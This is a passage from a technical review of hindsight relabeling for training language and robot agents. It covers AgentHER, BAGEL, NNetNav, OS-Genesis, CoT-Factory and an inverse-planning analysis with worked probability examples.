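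The original pair stays in the training data, so the same response gets a reward of 1 under the shortened instruction and 0 under the full one. This contrast teaches the model what the deleted constraint requires. Because the method only deletes text, it can't produce a request that nobody would make, although the judge model may be wrong about which constraints the response met.

### AgentHER

Deleting constraints works when the original instruction is a list of parts. But an agent that spends 20 steps on websites may have achieved something that wasn't in the instruction, and a model has to infer what it was. In Ding's AgentHER, this takes four stages. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a list of their open issues that haven't been updated in 30 days on a software project. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered them for recent updates, got eight, and reported eight open issues,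 none of them stale.

In the failure-detection stage, a model (GPT-4o mini) classifies the failure into one of six types and judges whether the attempt is worth saving. It discards crashes and attempts with serious reasoning errors, such as invented observations. Here it found a violated constraint, which is a mild failure. In the outcome-extraction stage, the model lists what the agent found or did, using only facts that appear in the recording.

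In the relabeling stage, GPT-4o mini uses that list to write a new request. The request must be supported by the recording, sound like something a user would ask, and match the original in complexity. In the example, the new request was to list all open issues assigned to the user, with their labels and last-updated dates. A second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, then compares the request with the full trajectory. Ding chose a model from another family because a second judgment from the same model would be much less independent. The relabeler has up to three tries to satisfy both judges. If all three fail, a fallback can accept a request that only the first judge found adequate, at a slightly lower confidence.

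The final stage saves each accepted pair in three formats. Two are ordinary demonstrations that train the model to respond to the new request with the recorded actions, one as a single long reply and the other as a conversation of several turns. The third is a preference pair that trains the model to assign those actions a higher probability under the new request than under the original one.

Both judges accepted the example, but it isn't a good demonstration. If 11 issues were open and eight had recent updates, three were stale, so the original question had an answer that the agent missed. The agent's final message also doesn't satisfy the new request, because it gives a wrong count of open issues and no list. The judges accepted it because the list appears on a page the agent visited. Since AgentHER changes only the request, a model trained on this pair would learn to collect the right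 information and then give the wrong reply.

Three annotators, who did not know the original requests, found few bad labels in a sample of relabeled WebArena trajectories. They rated 94.1% of the labels valid when one judge had accepted them, and 97.1% with the added checks. But that is about 10 bad labels out of 169 and 4 out of 137, so the improvement could be due to chance. On ToolBench, precision rose from 92.3% to 96.0%. The filter also discarded useful data, since the annotators rated more than a third of the rejected labels valid.

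WebArena has 812 tasks on realistic copies of websites, and ToolBench has more than 16,000 tasks that require calling software tools. Ding used the older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the agent to collect 3,000 failures and 500 successes on 612 of the WebArena tasks, and kept the other 200 for testing. AgentHER accepted 2,144 of the failures. The table gives success rates in percent for two of the four models Ding trained.

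| Training data | GPT-4o, WebArena | Qwen2.5-7B, WebArena | GPT-4o, ToolBench | Qwen2.5-7B, ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 8.2 | 53.2 | 44.6 |
| Failures, not relabeled | 18.0 | 13.9 | 61.4 | 54.8 |
| Successes only | 22.3 | 17.8 | 67.8 | 61.2 |
| Successes plus workflows extracted from them | 25.6 | 22.4 | 72.4 | 66.4 |
| AgentHER, one judge | 28.7 | 25.7 | 73.9 | 71.0 |
| AgentHER, two judges | 29.9 | 26.5 | 75.4 | 72.6 |

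The second row controls for the amount of data by training on the same 3,000 failures without relabeling. This helped every model, perhaps because even a failed attempt shows how to operate a website. AgentHER did much better with the same failures, but the comparison isn't perfectly matched because its models also trained on the 500 successes, while Ding describes the control as the failures alone.

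In a cleaner test of the labels, Ding gave the failures random new requests instead of inferred ones. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 20.4% on WebArena, compared with 26.5% for the full method, so accurate labels account for about 6 points. The random version still beat training on successes alone by 2.6 points, so some of AgentHER's advantage over that baseline probably comes from having more trajectories rather than from the labels' accuracy. Leaving out the preference pairs lowered the full method's score to 24.0%. The second judge added only 0.8 points, or fewer than two of the 200 test tasks.

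With a single judge, relabeling produced the largest gains on WebArena for incomplete attempts (11.0 points) and violated constraints (9.6). Gains were smallest for tool errors (2.0), where a crash often leaves nothing to describe. Relabeling all the WebArena data cost $2.98 and took 26 minutes.

The models that Ding trained all date from 2024, and before training even the best of them failed about four in five WebArena test tasks. Current agents are far more capable, so relabeling may help them less. Ding saw signs of this when Qwen2.5-7B replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo as the source of new failures. Over two more rounds of collecting, relabeling and retraining, the Qwen model's success rate rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%, and the share of failures that AgentHER accepted fell from 71.5% to 66.0%.

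A stricter way to check a new request is to have the agent attempt it. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) have a model write a task that a failed attempt would have solved, then run the agent again on that task. About half of the failures became successes. The researchers used these successes to write a library of instructions that the agent can look up, without changing the model. Running the agent again takes more computation than asking a judge model, but it tests whether the agent can do the new task.

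### Learning from Hindsight

Time on a physical robot is scarcer than computation, so a robot's failed attempts are worth learning from. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) relabel failures while the robot is still learning. Their robots run vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. If a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts a roll of tape there instead, the attempt can be relabeled "put the tape in the bowl". Practice at that task should help with the original one, because both involve putting something in the same bowl.

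Xu and colleagues build on group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method first used for language models. The policy attempts each instruction several times, and GRPO scores every attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. This happens with most of a weak policy's groups, because it fails most of the time.

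When a group's average reward is below 0.8, the method picks one failed attempt at random and gives a vision-language model the video and a list of the objects in the scene. The model may answer "Nothing" if the robot never touched anything, and the method then discards the label. Otherwise, the model writes a short instruction for what the robot did. In a separate query, the same model judges every attempt in the group against that instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for uncertain cases. All the attempts have to share one instruction because GRPO compares their rewards, which would otherwise measure success at different tasks.

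GRPO assumes that the policy produced the attempts while following the instruction it is now learning. After relabeling, that is no longer true. The usual correction weights each action by how much more or less likely it would be under the new instruction:

weight = p(action | observation, new instruction) / p(action | observation, original instruction)

For example, if the robot would reach for the tape 40% of the time under the new instruction but did so 20% of the time under the original, reaching for the tape gets a weight of 2. An exact correction multiplies the weights of all the steps so far, because earlier actions determined which situations the robot got into. Over a long attempt, that product usually becomes too small to be useful. A typical weight was 0.94, and 0.94 multiplied by itself 100 times is 0.002. In Xu and colleagues' data, the median product was about two trillionths,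 and a sixth of the products were so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

They therefore use only the weight of the current step. This introduces bias because it ignores how the new instruction would have changed the earlier steps, but it keeps training stable. The exact correction did worse than GRPO with no relabeling. Hindsight experience replay avoids this problem because its off-policy algorithm learns the value of an action from what happened next, regardless of what led the policy to choose it. AgentHER trains the model to reproduce the recorded actions without such a correction.

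Xu and colleagues tested relabeling in simulation on four sets of ten tasks whose instructions differed from those in the robot's demonstrations. On average, relabeling matched GRPO's best performance after 6 training steps, while GRPO needed about 30, so relabeling used roughly a fifth as many attempts. GRPO could learn from only 20–40% of its groups of attempts, while relabeling could learn from 70–80%. Relabeling saves robot time but not computation, because the vision-language model took about two and a half minutes per training step on eight high-end processors.

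The researchers also checked whether the meaning of the labels mattered. Paraphrasing the original instruction, re-scoring the attempts without changing the instruction, and assigning random rewards all gave little improvement over GRPO. When the task was to close a microwave door, a policy that started with no successes eventually reached 94% success, but it ended at 0% when the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups. Learning slowed when they removed the "Nothing" answer, the "unsure" answer or the list of objects. They adapted the 2023 method of Zhang, Liu and colleagues to one set of tasks, where it reached 1.5% success after 20 steps, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for the researchers' own method.

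Some labels were still wrong. In one example, the robot was supposed to put a wine bottle in a bowl, but the vision-language model's label was "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl". The scoring query may catch such an error by giving the attempts no reward, but the same model does the labeling and the scoring, so it may also repeat its mistake. The method also needs varied failures, because a robot that makes the same useless movement every time gives the model little to describe.

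For the test on a physical arm, Xu and colleagues trained a policy on 20 demonstrations of each of nine tasks, then asked it to put the green container in the bowl, which it had never done. At first it often grabbed the tape regardless of the instruction. Those attempts counted only as failures under GRPO, but relabeling turned them into examples of following an instruction to pick up the tape. After 160 attempts, the policy trained with relabeling succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 22% for GRPO alone. Each figure comes from a single training run on one task, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

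## How is behavior labeled when nobody stated a goal?

Hindsight relabeling, as in AgentHER, starts from an attempt at a known goal, but many records of behavior have no stated goal. Some come from software agents that explore a website to find out what the site can do. These agents have no particular task, so a label can only name something they achieved. Other records come from people, such as programmers saving changes to their code, whose goals are often missing from the records.

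### Agents that explore first

Random clicking on a website rarely adds up to a task that anyone would set. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *BAGEL*, dealt with this by revising the actions as well as the label. They used one language model, Google's PaLM 2, for every step:

1. An agent explores the site without an instruction, which produces a first trajectory.
2. A relabeler writes an instruction to fit the trajectory.
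3. A judge model decides whether the trajectory satisfies the instruction. If it does, the pair is finished.
4. If it doesn't, an agent attempts the instruction from the beginning. The new trajectory goes back to step 2, for up to five rounds.

Each round changes which trajectories are common:

p_new(τ) = Σ p_old(τ′) × p(g | τ′) × p(τ | g)

Here τ′ is an old trajectory, g is an instruction the relabeler might write for it, and τ is what the agent might do when given g. The sum runs over every τ′ and g. The loop therefore favors trajectories that are easy to describe and that the agent can produce from the description.

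When the agent received a new task, Murty and colleagues put the most similar pairs in its prompt as examples, rather than training a model on the pairs. On ten of the harder tasks from MiniWoB++, a collection of small artificial web pages, this raised the average score from 46.8 to 61.0. Pairs from a single round of labeling, with no revision, gave 53.0. Starting the loop from an invented instruction instead of a trajectory gave 56.0.

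Some of the examples' benefit came just from showing the agent valid actions. On ToolQA, a set of questions that require databases and other tools, the agent scored 40.9 without examples and 42.2 with them. When the researchers shuffled the instructions among the examples, it still scored 41.4. In some examples, the actions didn't carry out the instruction, and removing these added another 7 points on MiniWoB++. The loop also covered some tasks narrowly. Every flight-booking example was for a flight in December, while the test dates were more evenly spread.

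Real websites offer far more possible actions than these small pages, so most long explorations lead nowhere useful. Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024) followed up with *NNetNav*, which ends unpromising explorations early. They reasoned that a complex task breaks down into simpler ones, so the first part of a useful trajectory should itself be a sensible task. After every four actions, a relabeler writes an instruction that describes everything the agent has done so far, and a judge model accepts or rejects it. If the judge accepts it, the instruction and the actions are added to the dataset and the agent continues, up to 40 actions; otherwise, the exploration ends. In a test on WebArena's websites, more than 60% of explorations had ended by the 16th action.

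An exploring agent may take a roundabout route, so NNetNav has a model revisit each page in the trajectory and write a new action for it, this time knowing the instruction. The new actions are more purposeful, but each may not match the page that follows it, which still results from the old action. In the main experiment, an agent also attempted each instruction twice more, and a judge model picked the best of the three trajectories.

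Murty and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to collect 10,272 demonstrations from 20 websites, 15 of them live, and trained the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on them. Training on demonstrations from the WebArena benchmark's sites raised the smaller model's success rate on that benchmark from 1.0% to 16.3%, slightly above GPT-4's 14.1%. Training on demonstrations from the live sites raised its success rate on WebVoyager, which tests agents on live websites, from 4.4% to 35.2%. The skills transferred only partly, since the model trained on live sites reached 9.5% on WebArena.

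### Tasks imagined from a single click

*OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses much less of the exploration. A simple program explores an app or website by clicking, typing and scrolling, and saves a screenshot before and after each action. GPT-4o describes what the action did, such as "click the dropdown to display options", then imagines a larger task that could include this step, such as "configure application settings". GPT-4o then attempts the larger task from the start, and that attempt becomes the training example. GPT-4o uses the original action only to come up with a task, so the final instruction doesn't explain any behavior that had already happened.

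Some of these attempts fail, but OS-Genesis keeps them. A judge model scores every attempt from 1 to 5 for completeness and coherence, and OS-Genesis samples attempts for training in proportion to their scores. An attempt that scores 5 is sampled five times as often as one that scores 1.

The researchers compared this method with having GPT-4o invent tasks from an app's opening screen and a few examples. Qwen2-VL-7B trained on OS-Genesis data succeeded 17.4% of the time on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated phone, compared with 6.3% when trained on the invented tasks and 9.8% on a larger set of them. OS-Genesis tasks also made better training data than 500 tasks written by people, when GPT-4o carried out both sets. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of the human-written tasks didn't fit the current state of the apps and that GPT-4o may have misread others. Recordings of people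 carrying out the human-written tasks were better training data than OS-Genesis's recordings.

A single click reveals little about the rest of a website, so many of the imagined tasks turn out to be impossible. An earlier method, Explorer, instead starts with a rough task and refines it at every step, but *SynthAgent* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that this can be worse. In the paper's tests, Explorer changed the task 8.6 times per attempt on average, and 68% of attempts ran out of steps before finishing anything. SynthAgent changes the task only when something goes wrong, such as when the task mentions an item that doesn't exist. Afterward, a model deletes steps that no longer serve the final task.

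Wang, Hao and Yang (2026), in *SynWeaver*, observe that when SynthAgent revises tasks to fit the actions, the results often read like a list of steps instead of something a user would ask for. Berkovitch and colleagues found a similar fault in instructions inferred from screen recordings. SynWeaver first maps a website's pages and buttons, trains a model on that map to propose tasks, and then revises the task and the actions together when they conflict.

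The table gives success rates on WebArena from two studies that tested several of these methods under common training conditions.

| Source of training data | SynthAgent study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SynWeaver study, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 12.0% |
| Tasks invented without exploring | 11.5% | not tested |
| Explorer | 4.4% | not tested |
| NNetNav | not tested | 14.2% |
| OS-Genesis | 13.3% | 15.9% |
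| SynthAgent | 20.8% | 16.8% |
| SynWeaver | not tested | 19.9% |

In both studies, the researchers' own method won. SynWeaver solved only seven more of the 226 test tasks than SynthAgent. All the trained models in that study first learned from descriptions of WebArena's pages and buttons, and that training alone gave 14.2%. NNetNav's demonstrations added nothing overall to that score, and OS-Genesis's added less than 2 points. The comparison may be unfair to the older methods, because the researchers used publicly released data for them but generated SynWeaver's data with newer Gemini models.

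In *AutoSurfer*, Faisal, Wu and colleagues (2026) again use the whole exploration. They infer each task from the full path that led to a page, then give that path as a hint to the agent that carries out the task. Their model reached 24.2% on WebArena, compared with 19.6% for the best earlier method they tested.

### Setting the task first

The alternative is to write the task before anyone carries it out. Lù and Reddy (2026) do this in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*. They call their method Agent-as-Annotators because it copies how people build web datasets, with one person designing tasks, another carrying them out and a third checking the results. In their method, Gemini 3 Pro fills all three roles.

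In the role of designer, the model explores a website as one of 250 invented users and writes two tasks based on what it found. It also writes hints about what success should look like, such as a confirmation message on the settings page. An agent then attempts each task on a freshly reset copy of the site, seeing only the task. A judge model uses the hints to decide whether the attempt succeeded, and the method keeps only the successes. Out of 3,000 tasks, 2,322 produced a usable trajectory.

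The four main methods differ in how much of the original exploration survives in the training data.

| Method | Before the instruction is final | Actions in the training example |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | A trajectory, possibly revised several times | The latest trajectory, which the relabeler then described |
| NNetNav | Up to 40 exploratory actions | A new action for each page visited, or a fresh attempt if it scored better |
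| OS-Genesis | One action and its effect | A fresh attempt |
| Agent-as-Annotators | An exploration of the site | A fresh attempt |

Labeling behavior afterward makes it likely that the task is possible, since the agent has already done something close to it. A model that invents tasks from a home page may invent impossible ones. Murty and colleagues give the example of a request to delete the first post on a forum, which the user may not have permission to do. The model also can't write tasks about people and projects that appear only deeper in the site. Agent-as-Annotators largely avoids both problems by exploring the site before writing tasks.

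When the task is set first, the agent is trying to do what the label describes, so its actions and written reasoning serve that goal from the first step. The check is also better because the hints in Agent-as-Annotators come from a separate exploration. When a relabeler writes an instruction from a trajectory and a judge model reads the same trajectory, both can misread it in the same way. The drawback is that 678 attempts went unused. The failed tasks were probably harder than average, so the resulting data leans toward what the agent could already do.

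The NNetNav experiments directly compare training on tasks set in advance with training on NNetNav's data, using GPT-4o mini to produce all the data. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.2% on WebArena after training on the preset tasks and 7.2% after training on NNetNav's data. When the researchers kept NNetNav's instructions but had an agent attempt them afresh, the score was 6.0%. Better instructions therefore explain a little over half of the difference, and the explored trajectories explain the rest. However, the experiment tested a weak version of setting tasks in advance, because those tasks came from the landing page alone.

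Lù and Reddy report a much higher success rate of 41.5% on WebArena. But their model, Qwen3.5-9B, already scored 31.0% before training, and they tested it on a different selection of tasks, so the higher rate isn't evidence that setting the task first is better. The choice of teacher may matter more than this order. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at 17–53% of the tasks, depending on the website, compared with 69–85% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models trained on Flash's data did worse on WebArena than those trained on Pro's, even though Flash's data contained more steps. Training on Pro's data also helped on unfamiliar software, raising success on the basic tasks in WorkArena, which tests agents on business software absent from the training data, from 33.3% to 51.5%.

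### Code changes and robot recordings

When people did the work, they had a goal, and sometimes part of the record of their work can be tested. Programmers save their work in commits, each a set of changes to the code. Many commits fix a bug that nobody described in writing. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a model write the missing bug reports.

Models given only the code change tended to write generic descriptions. Real bug reports often include a failing test and its output, so the researchers gave the models these as well. They looked for tests that failed before the commit and passed after it, and generated such tests where none existed. This produced 8,135 problems, over 2.5 times as many as they could have collected from written reports.

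Jain and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successful attempts at the problems, not on the programmer's changes. A model trained on 400 attempts at inferred problems solved 27.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, while one trained on 400 attempts at problems from real reports solved 28.0%. The inferred problems were about as useful for training as real ones. They may still have missed what the programmer wanted, because a test can show that a bug is gone but not whether fixing it was the whole purpose of the change.

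Robot recordings have the opposite problem because one recording can illustrate many instructions. If a robot picks up the leftmost of three cans, it has also picked up a can and taken a first step toward clearing the table. *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022) used 80,000 recordings of people steering a robot in an office kitchen. The operators followed 551 standard commands, such as "pick apple", which left out most of what the recordings could teach.

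The researchers paid people to describe 2,800 of the recordings in their own words, based on the first and last frames. They used these descriptions to train CLIP, a model that measures how well text matches an image. CLIP then compared the other recordings with 18,719 candidate instructions, some from the human descriptions and some from GPT-3. Matches above a confidence threshold became labels. The table shows how the robot did on 60 new instructions.

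| Labels added | Number | Accurate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 42.5% |
| High threshold | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |
| Medium threshold | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Low threshold | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Best match for every recording | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Ten best matches for every recording | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |

Each success rate comes from about 80 trials, so the gap between the medium and high thresholds is only three trials. It is clearer that labels helped even when nearly a third were wrong, and that adding many more at lower accuracy removed the benefit. Rewording the existing instructions without using the images also hurt, with success rates of 27.5% when a program swapped in synonyms and 30.0% when GPT-3 proposed new instructions. CLIP used only the first and last frames, so its labels couldn't describe how the robot moved in between.

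### Edits and follow-up messages

A conversation with an assistant does contain a request, but the request may leave out something that mattered to the user. What the user does with the answer can help show what was left out.

Suppose someone asks for a summary of a report and gets 400 words. In this invented example, there is a 30% chance they wanted a single paragraph and a 70% chance they wanted a full summary. People who wanted a paragraph cut the text down 80% of the time, and the others do so 10% of the time. If this user cuts it down, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they wanted a paragraph from 30% to 77%. If they leave it alone, the probability falls to 9%.

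Many people leave without editing an answer they dislike. Suppose that half of those who would have edited the summary close the window instead. An edit is then as informative as before, but the probability falls only to 21% without one. A developer who counts every unedited answer as a success would overestimate how often the assistant understood the request.

After a user edits a summary, the developer can add the inferred preference to the request, giving "summarize this report in one paragraph", and pair this new request with the edited summary. Follow-up messages are harder to use, because "make it shorter" is probably evidence about the original request, while "now translate it into French" is probably a new one. A user may also discover what they want only after seeing the first answer, in which case the revised request describes a goal they didn't have at the start.

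### Inferring the reasoning too

A recording of actions also lacks the reasons for them. People rarely write down why they clicked on something, and AI companies often hide the reasoning of their best models. *CoT-Factory* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to fill in the missing reasoning. The model receives the task, everything that happened so far and the next recorded action, but nothing that happened afterward. It then writes the thoughts that might have led to that action.

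To make training examples, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote its own reasoning and next action at 70,724 points in existing trajectories. Its action didn't have to match the recorded one. The researchers then reversed these examples, so that Qwen3.5-4B learned to produce the reasoning from the history and the action.

A long history can drown out a short action, and the reasoning may then drift toward some other action. To counter this, the model scores each possible next token twice, with and without the action, and combines the scores:

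score = score without action + w × (score with action − score without action)

With w = 2, the action has twice its usual influence. A judge model then checks whether the reasoning could plausibly lead to the action and whether the history supports each statement in the reasoning. The adjustment raised the share of reasoning that passed on the first try from 70% to 89%.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on trajectories after hiding the original reasoning from the model that filled in the gaps. They then trained another copy of Qwen3.5-4B on the completed trajectories and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

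| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.4% |
| Actions without reasoning | 3.3% |
| Actions with inferred reasoning | 27.0% |
| Actions with original reasoning | 28.5% |

Inferred reasoning gave 68% of the improvement that the original reasoning did, averaged over eight scores from six benchmarks. That average counts a decline on one benchmark, GAIA, as zero, and counting the decline as a loss lowers it to about 61%.

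These results show that the inferred reasoning is useful for training, but it may not match the reasoning behind the recorded actions, because the researchers never compared the two directly. One of their experiments suggests that the check can't distinguish them, since many different explanations evidently fit the same action. In that experiment, the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.3 to 1.0 to make the inferred reasoning more varied. More than 98% of steps still got an acceptable explanation within eight tries, and training on the more varied reasoning raised the model's success rate on a subset of tasks from 31.3% to 38.0%.

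Even the original text may not be faithful, since the reasoning a model writes doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. For people, the best available comparison would be recordings in which they explained each step as they worked. Researchers could also check the inferred reasoning against later actions. If the reasoning at one step includes a plan, that plan should predict what the person did next better than the earlier actions alone do. CoT-Factory doesn't give its model those later actions, so researchers could run this test on the model's output without new recordings.

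## In what sense are these methods inverse planning?

Inverse planning combines a prior over goals with the likelihood of the behavior under each goal. A backward model predicts the goal directly, without calculating the prior or the likelihood. Hindsight relabeling is a special case of inverse planning, although it often uses a very crude theory of how people act.

### The backward model as a shortcut

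A perfectly trained backward model would give each instruction x the probability with which it accompanied a text like y in the training pairs. By Bayes' rule, that probability is

p(x | y) = p(y | x) × p(x) / p(y)

where every term describes the training pairs. The model outputs the left side directly, without listing candidate instructions or working out how likely each one makes the text. Statisticians call this amortized inference, because the expensive work happens once, during training, and each later guess is cheap.

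The prior, p(x), comes from the training data even if nobody chose it. Suppose a page about pruning roses could answer either "How do I prune roses?" or "Write a blog post about pruning roses", but the second request is three times as likely to produce it. If how-to questions are nine times as common as blog requests in the training pairs, the backward model gives the question a probability of 75%. If the two were equally common, it would give the blog request a probability of 75%.

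Humpback's 3,200 seed pairs therefore influenced the backward model's prior over requests, as well as how it phrased them. For the many subjects that the seed pairs didn't cover, the prior must have come from LLaMA's earlier training. For a relabeler that developers only prompt, such as GPT-4o mini in AgentHER, the prior comes from all of the model's training and the wording of the prompt. A developer who knows how often users give each instruction could correct the prior by multiplying the instruction's probability by that frequency and dividing by its frequency in the training pairs.

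A forward model can check the likelihood, as the round-trip check in HSS-Synth roughly does. That check leaves out the prior in Bayes' rule, so instructions that give away most of the answer pass it. A request that dictates a document almost word for word makes that document very likely, but hardly anyone would make such a request.

### Relabeling as inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward function that an agent's behavior appears to optimize. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, showed that hindsight relabeling is a form of it. They assume a noisily rational agent and apply the assumption to whole trajectories. If R(τ, goal) is the total reward that trajectory τ earns under a goal, then

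p(τ | goal) = w(τ) × exp(R(τ, goal)) / Z(goal)

Here w(τ) is the probability that the world starts and responds as it did, given the agent's actions. The normalizer Z(goal) is the sum of w(τ) × exp(R(τ, goal)) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applying Bayes' rule gives

p(goal | τ) ∝ p(goal) × exp(R(τ, goal)) / Z(goal)

The factor w(τ) drops out because the world responds to actions in the same way whatever the goal is.

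The same formula describes the best way to relabel training data. Reinforcement learning searches for trajectories that earn high rewards for given goals, while relabeling searches for goals under which given trajectories earn high rewards. Eysenbach and colleagues define an ideal dataset in which goals follow the prior and trajectories follow the first formula. They prove that, for a fixed set of trajectories, drawing new goals from p(goal | τ) brings the data as close as possible to that ideal, although relabeling changes nothing if the policy is already ideal.

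One common form of hindsight experience replay results from setting the reward to 0 if the trajectory ends at the goal and to minus infinity otherwise. Then exp(R) is 1 for the state the agent reached and 0 for every other state, so the new goal is certain. The prior and Z don't matter here because only one candidate is left, but they do when goals are sentences, since one outcome can satisfy many of them.

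### Why the normalizer matters

Suppose half of all trajectories on a shopping site satisfy the vague goal "find something for the kitchen", and 1% satisfy the specific goal "find a blue kettle under $30". With the same all-or-nothing reward, Z is proportional to the share of trajectories that satisfy the goal. A trajectory that satisfies both scores 1 / 0.5 = 2 for the vague goal and 1 / 0.01 = 100 for the specific one. At equal priors, the specific goal is 50 times as likely, because an agent that wanted the kettle would always have found one, while an agent that wanted anything for the kitchen would have found one only one time in 50.

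Without Z, the two goals would score equally. But Z also needs a sensible prior to balance it. A goal that lists every click might fit one trajectory in a million, and with equal priors it would be 10,000 times as likely as the kettle goal. If users ask for something for the kitchen 50 times as often as they ask for that kettle, the prior offsets Z, and the kitchen and kettle goals are equally likely.

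The normalizer also corrects for rewards on different scales. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) points out that if one task always gives a point more reward than any other, labeling each trajectory with its highest-reward task gives them all the same label. Dividing by Z removes this advantage when trajectories have the same length, because a constant bonus multiplies exp(R) and Z by the same factor. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot by adding a constant to one task's reward. The constant had no effect when they used Z, but without Z too many trajectories were labeled with that task, and the policy trained on them did poorly.

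Calculating Z exactly would require summing over every possible trajectory, so Eysenbach and colleagues estimate it from other experience in the same training batch. Li and colleagues instead draw candidate tasks at random and choose the one on which the new trajectory matches or beats the largest share of recent trajectories. They break ties by choosing the task on which the new trajectory's reward most exceeds what the current policy usually earns. In the kettle example, both goals tie in the ranking. If the policy achieves the vague goal half the time and the specific one 1% of the time, the differences are 0.5 for the vague goal and 0.99 for the specific one, so they choose the specific goal.

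They checked these methods on 1,000 trajectories from a trained policy whose tasks they knew. The policy had to move a point to a target while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its energy use. Ranking recovered each task's energy penalty fairly well, though with some noise. The tie-breaking rule on its own was slightly more precise but failed when the penalty was large, and choosing the highest reward did poorly. In another example, the point took a curved path, and the ranking method chose a task with an obstacle inside the curve. Without the obstacle, a straight line would have been better, so the obstacle explained the detour.

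### Where the analogy fails

The ranking method could explain the detour because the rewards accounted for obstacles and energy as well as the target. A relabeler for language agents usually looks only for a request that the trajectory satisfies. It doesn't model what the actor believed, how much effort each option would have taken or what mistakes the actor might have made.

This can matter a lot, as in the case of the hockey player whose shot missed to the right. Suppose that 99% of players in this position aim at the net and 1% aim at the spot where the puck landed, and that the puck lands on that spot in 10% of shots aimed at the net and 80% of shots aimed at the spot. Inverse planning then gives a 93% probability that the player was aiming at the net. Hindsight relabeling treats the spot as the target with certainty, because the puck landed there. That label is useful for teaching a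 policy to hit the spot, but it is probably wrong about what the player wanted.

Back-translation has a different problem because most web pages weren't written in response to an instruction. The backward model can only estimate which instruction would have led to the text if the page had come from the seed collection. The page's author had a goal, such as attracting customers, but the inferred instruction may not express it.

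Bayes' rule also compares only the candidates it is given. A backward model will write an instruction even for a page of navigation links, because its probabilities must add up to 1 however badly every instruction fits. Curation adds a check on whether the best candidate is good enough. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) tested a similar idea in reinforcement learning by letting some outcomes count as failures for every task. This change hurt when data was scarce and helped when it was plentiful. Even with good candidates and an exact calculation, observing behavior can't distinguish between goals that predict the same behavior.

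### The luck problem

Relabeling gives a lucky success the same credit as a skillful one. Suppose a policy takes a risky action 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. The risky action reaches the goal half the time, and the safe one always does. The policy's success rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 55%.

A new policy now learns to imitate the trajectories that reached the goal. The risky action accounts for 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%, of them, so the new policy takes it 82% of the time and succeeds 59% of the time. Always taking the safe action would succeed 100% of the time. The new policy doesn't learn about the risk from the failed attempts, because relabeling treats each one as a successful attempt to reach the state where it ended.

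Collecting new attempts at the same goal and repeating the process would help, because each round halves the ratio of risky to safe actions.

| Round of imitation | Takes the risky action | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 55% |
| 1 | 82% | 59% |
| 2 | 69% | 65% |
| 3 | 53% | 74% |
| 4 | 36% | 82% |

Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exactly imitating successes never lowers the success rate when there is a single definition of success. For a single choice, the proportional gain equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average. In the example above, this is 0.0225 / 0.3025, or 7.4%, which raises the success rate from 55% to 59%. The gain can be tiny. If a policy chooses equally between actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1%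 of the possible improvement.

A stricter threshold for success can help or hurt. Russo gives an example with 100 options, of which 99 yield an average reward of 0.5 but vary widely and one reliably yields about 0.9. Imitating only the choices whose reward exceeded a fairly high threshold favors the reliable option. If the threshold is too high, the erratic options exceed it more often than the reliable one does, and the new policy does worse than the original.

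Chance of this kind doesn't arise while a language model writes a response, because the token it chooses is always the one added to the text. It can arise when an agent uses a live website, where search results change and another customer may buy the last ticket.

### Several goals can make it worse

Relabeling usually mixes attempts at many goals, a case Russo's guarantee doesn't cover. Eysenbach and colleagues' 2022 paper divides the process into two steps. The first averages the policy's actions in a given situation across all its goals. The second improves on this average by giving more weight to actions that often achieved the new goal, but the average may be much worse than the original policy.

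For example, suppose a policy always takes the safe action when asked for goal A and the risky one when asked for goal B, and the two requests are equally common. The risky action also achieves A half the time. So one third of the trajectories that achieve A used the risky action, and a policy trained on them succeeds at A only 83% of the time, down from 100%.

The researchers' correction is to train a second policy that ignores the goal, and then calculate

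new probability ∝ old probability × (relabeled policy / goal-free policy)

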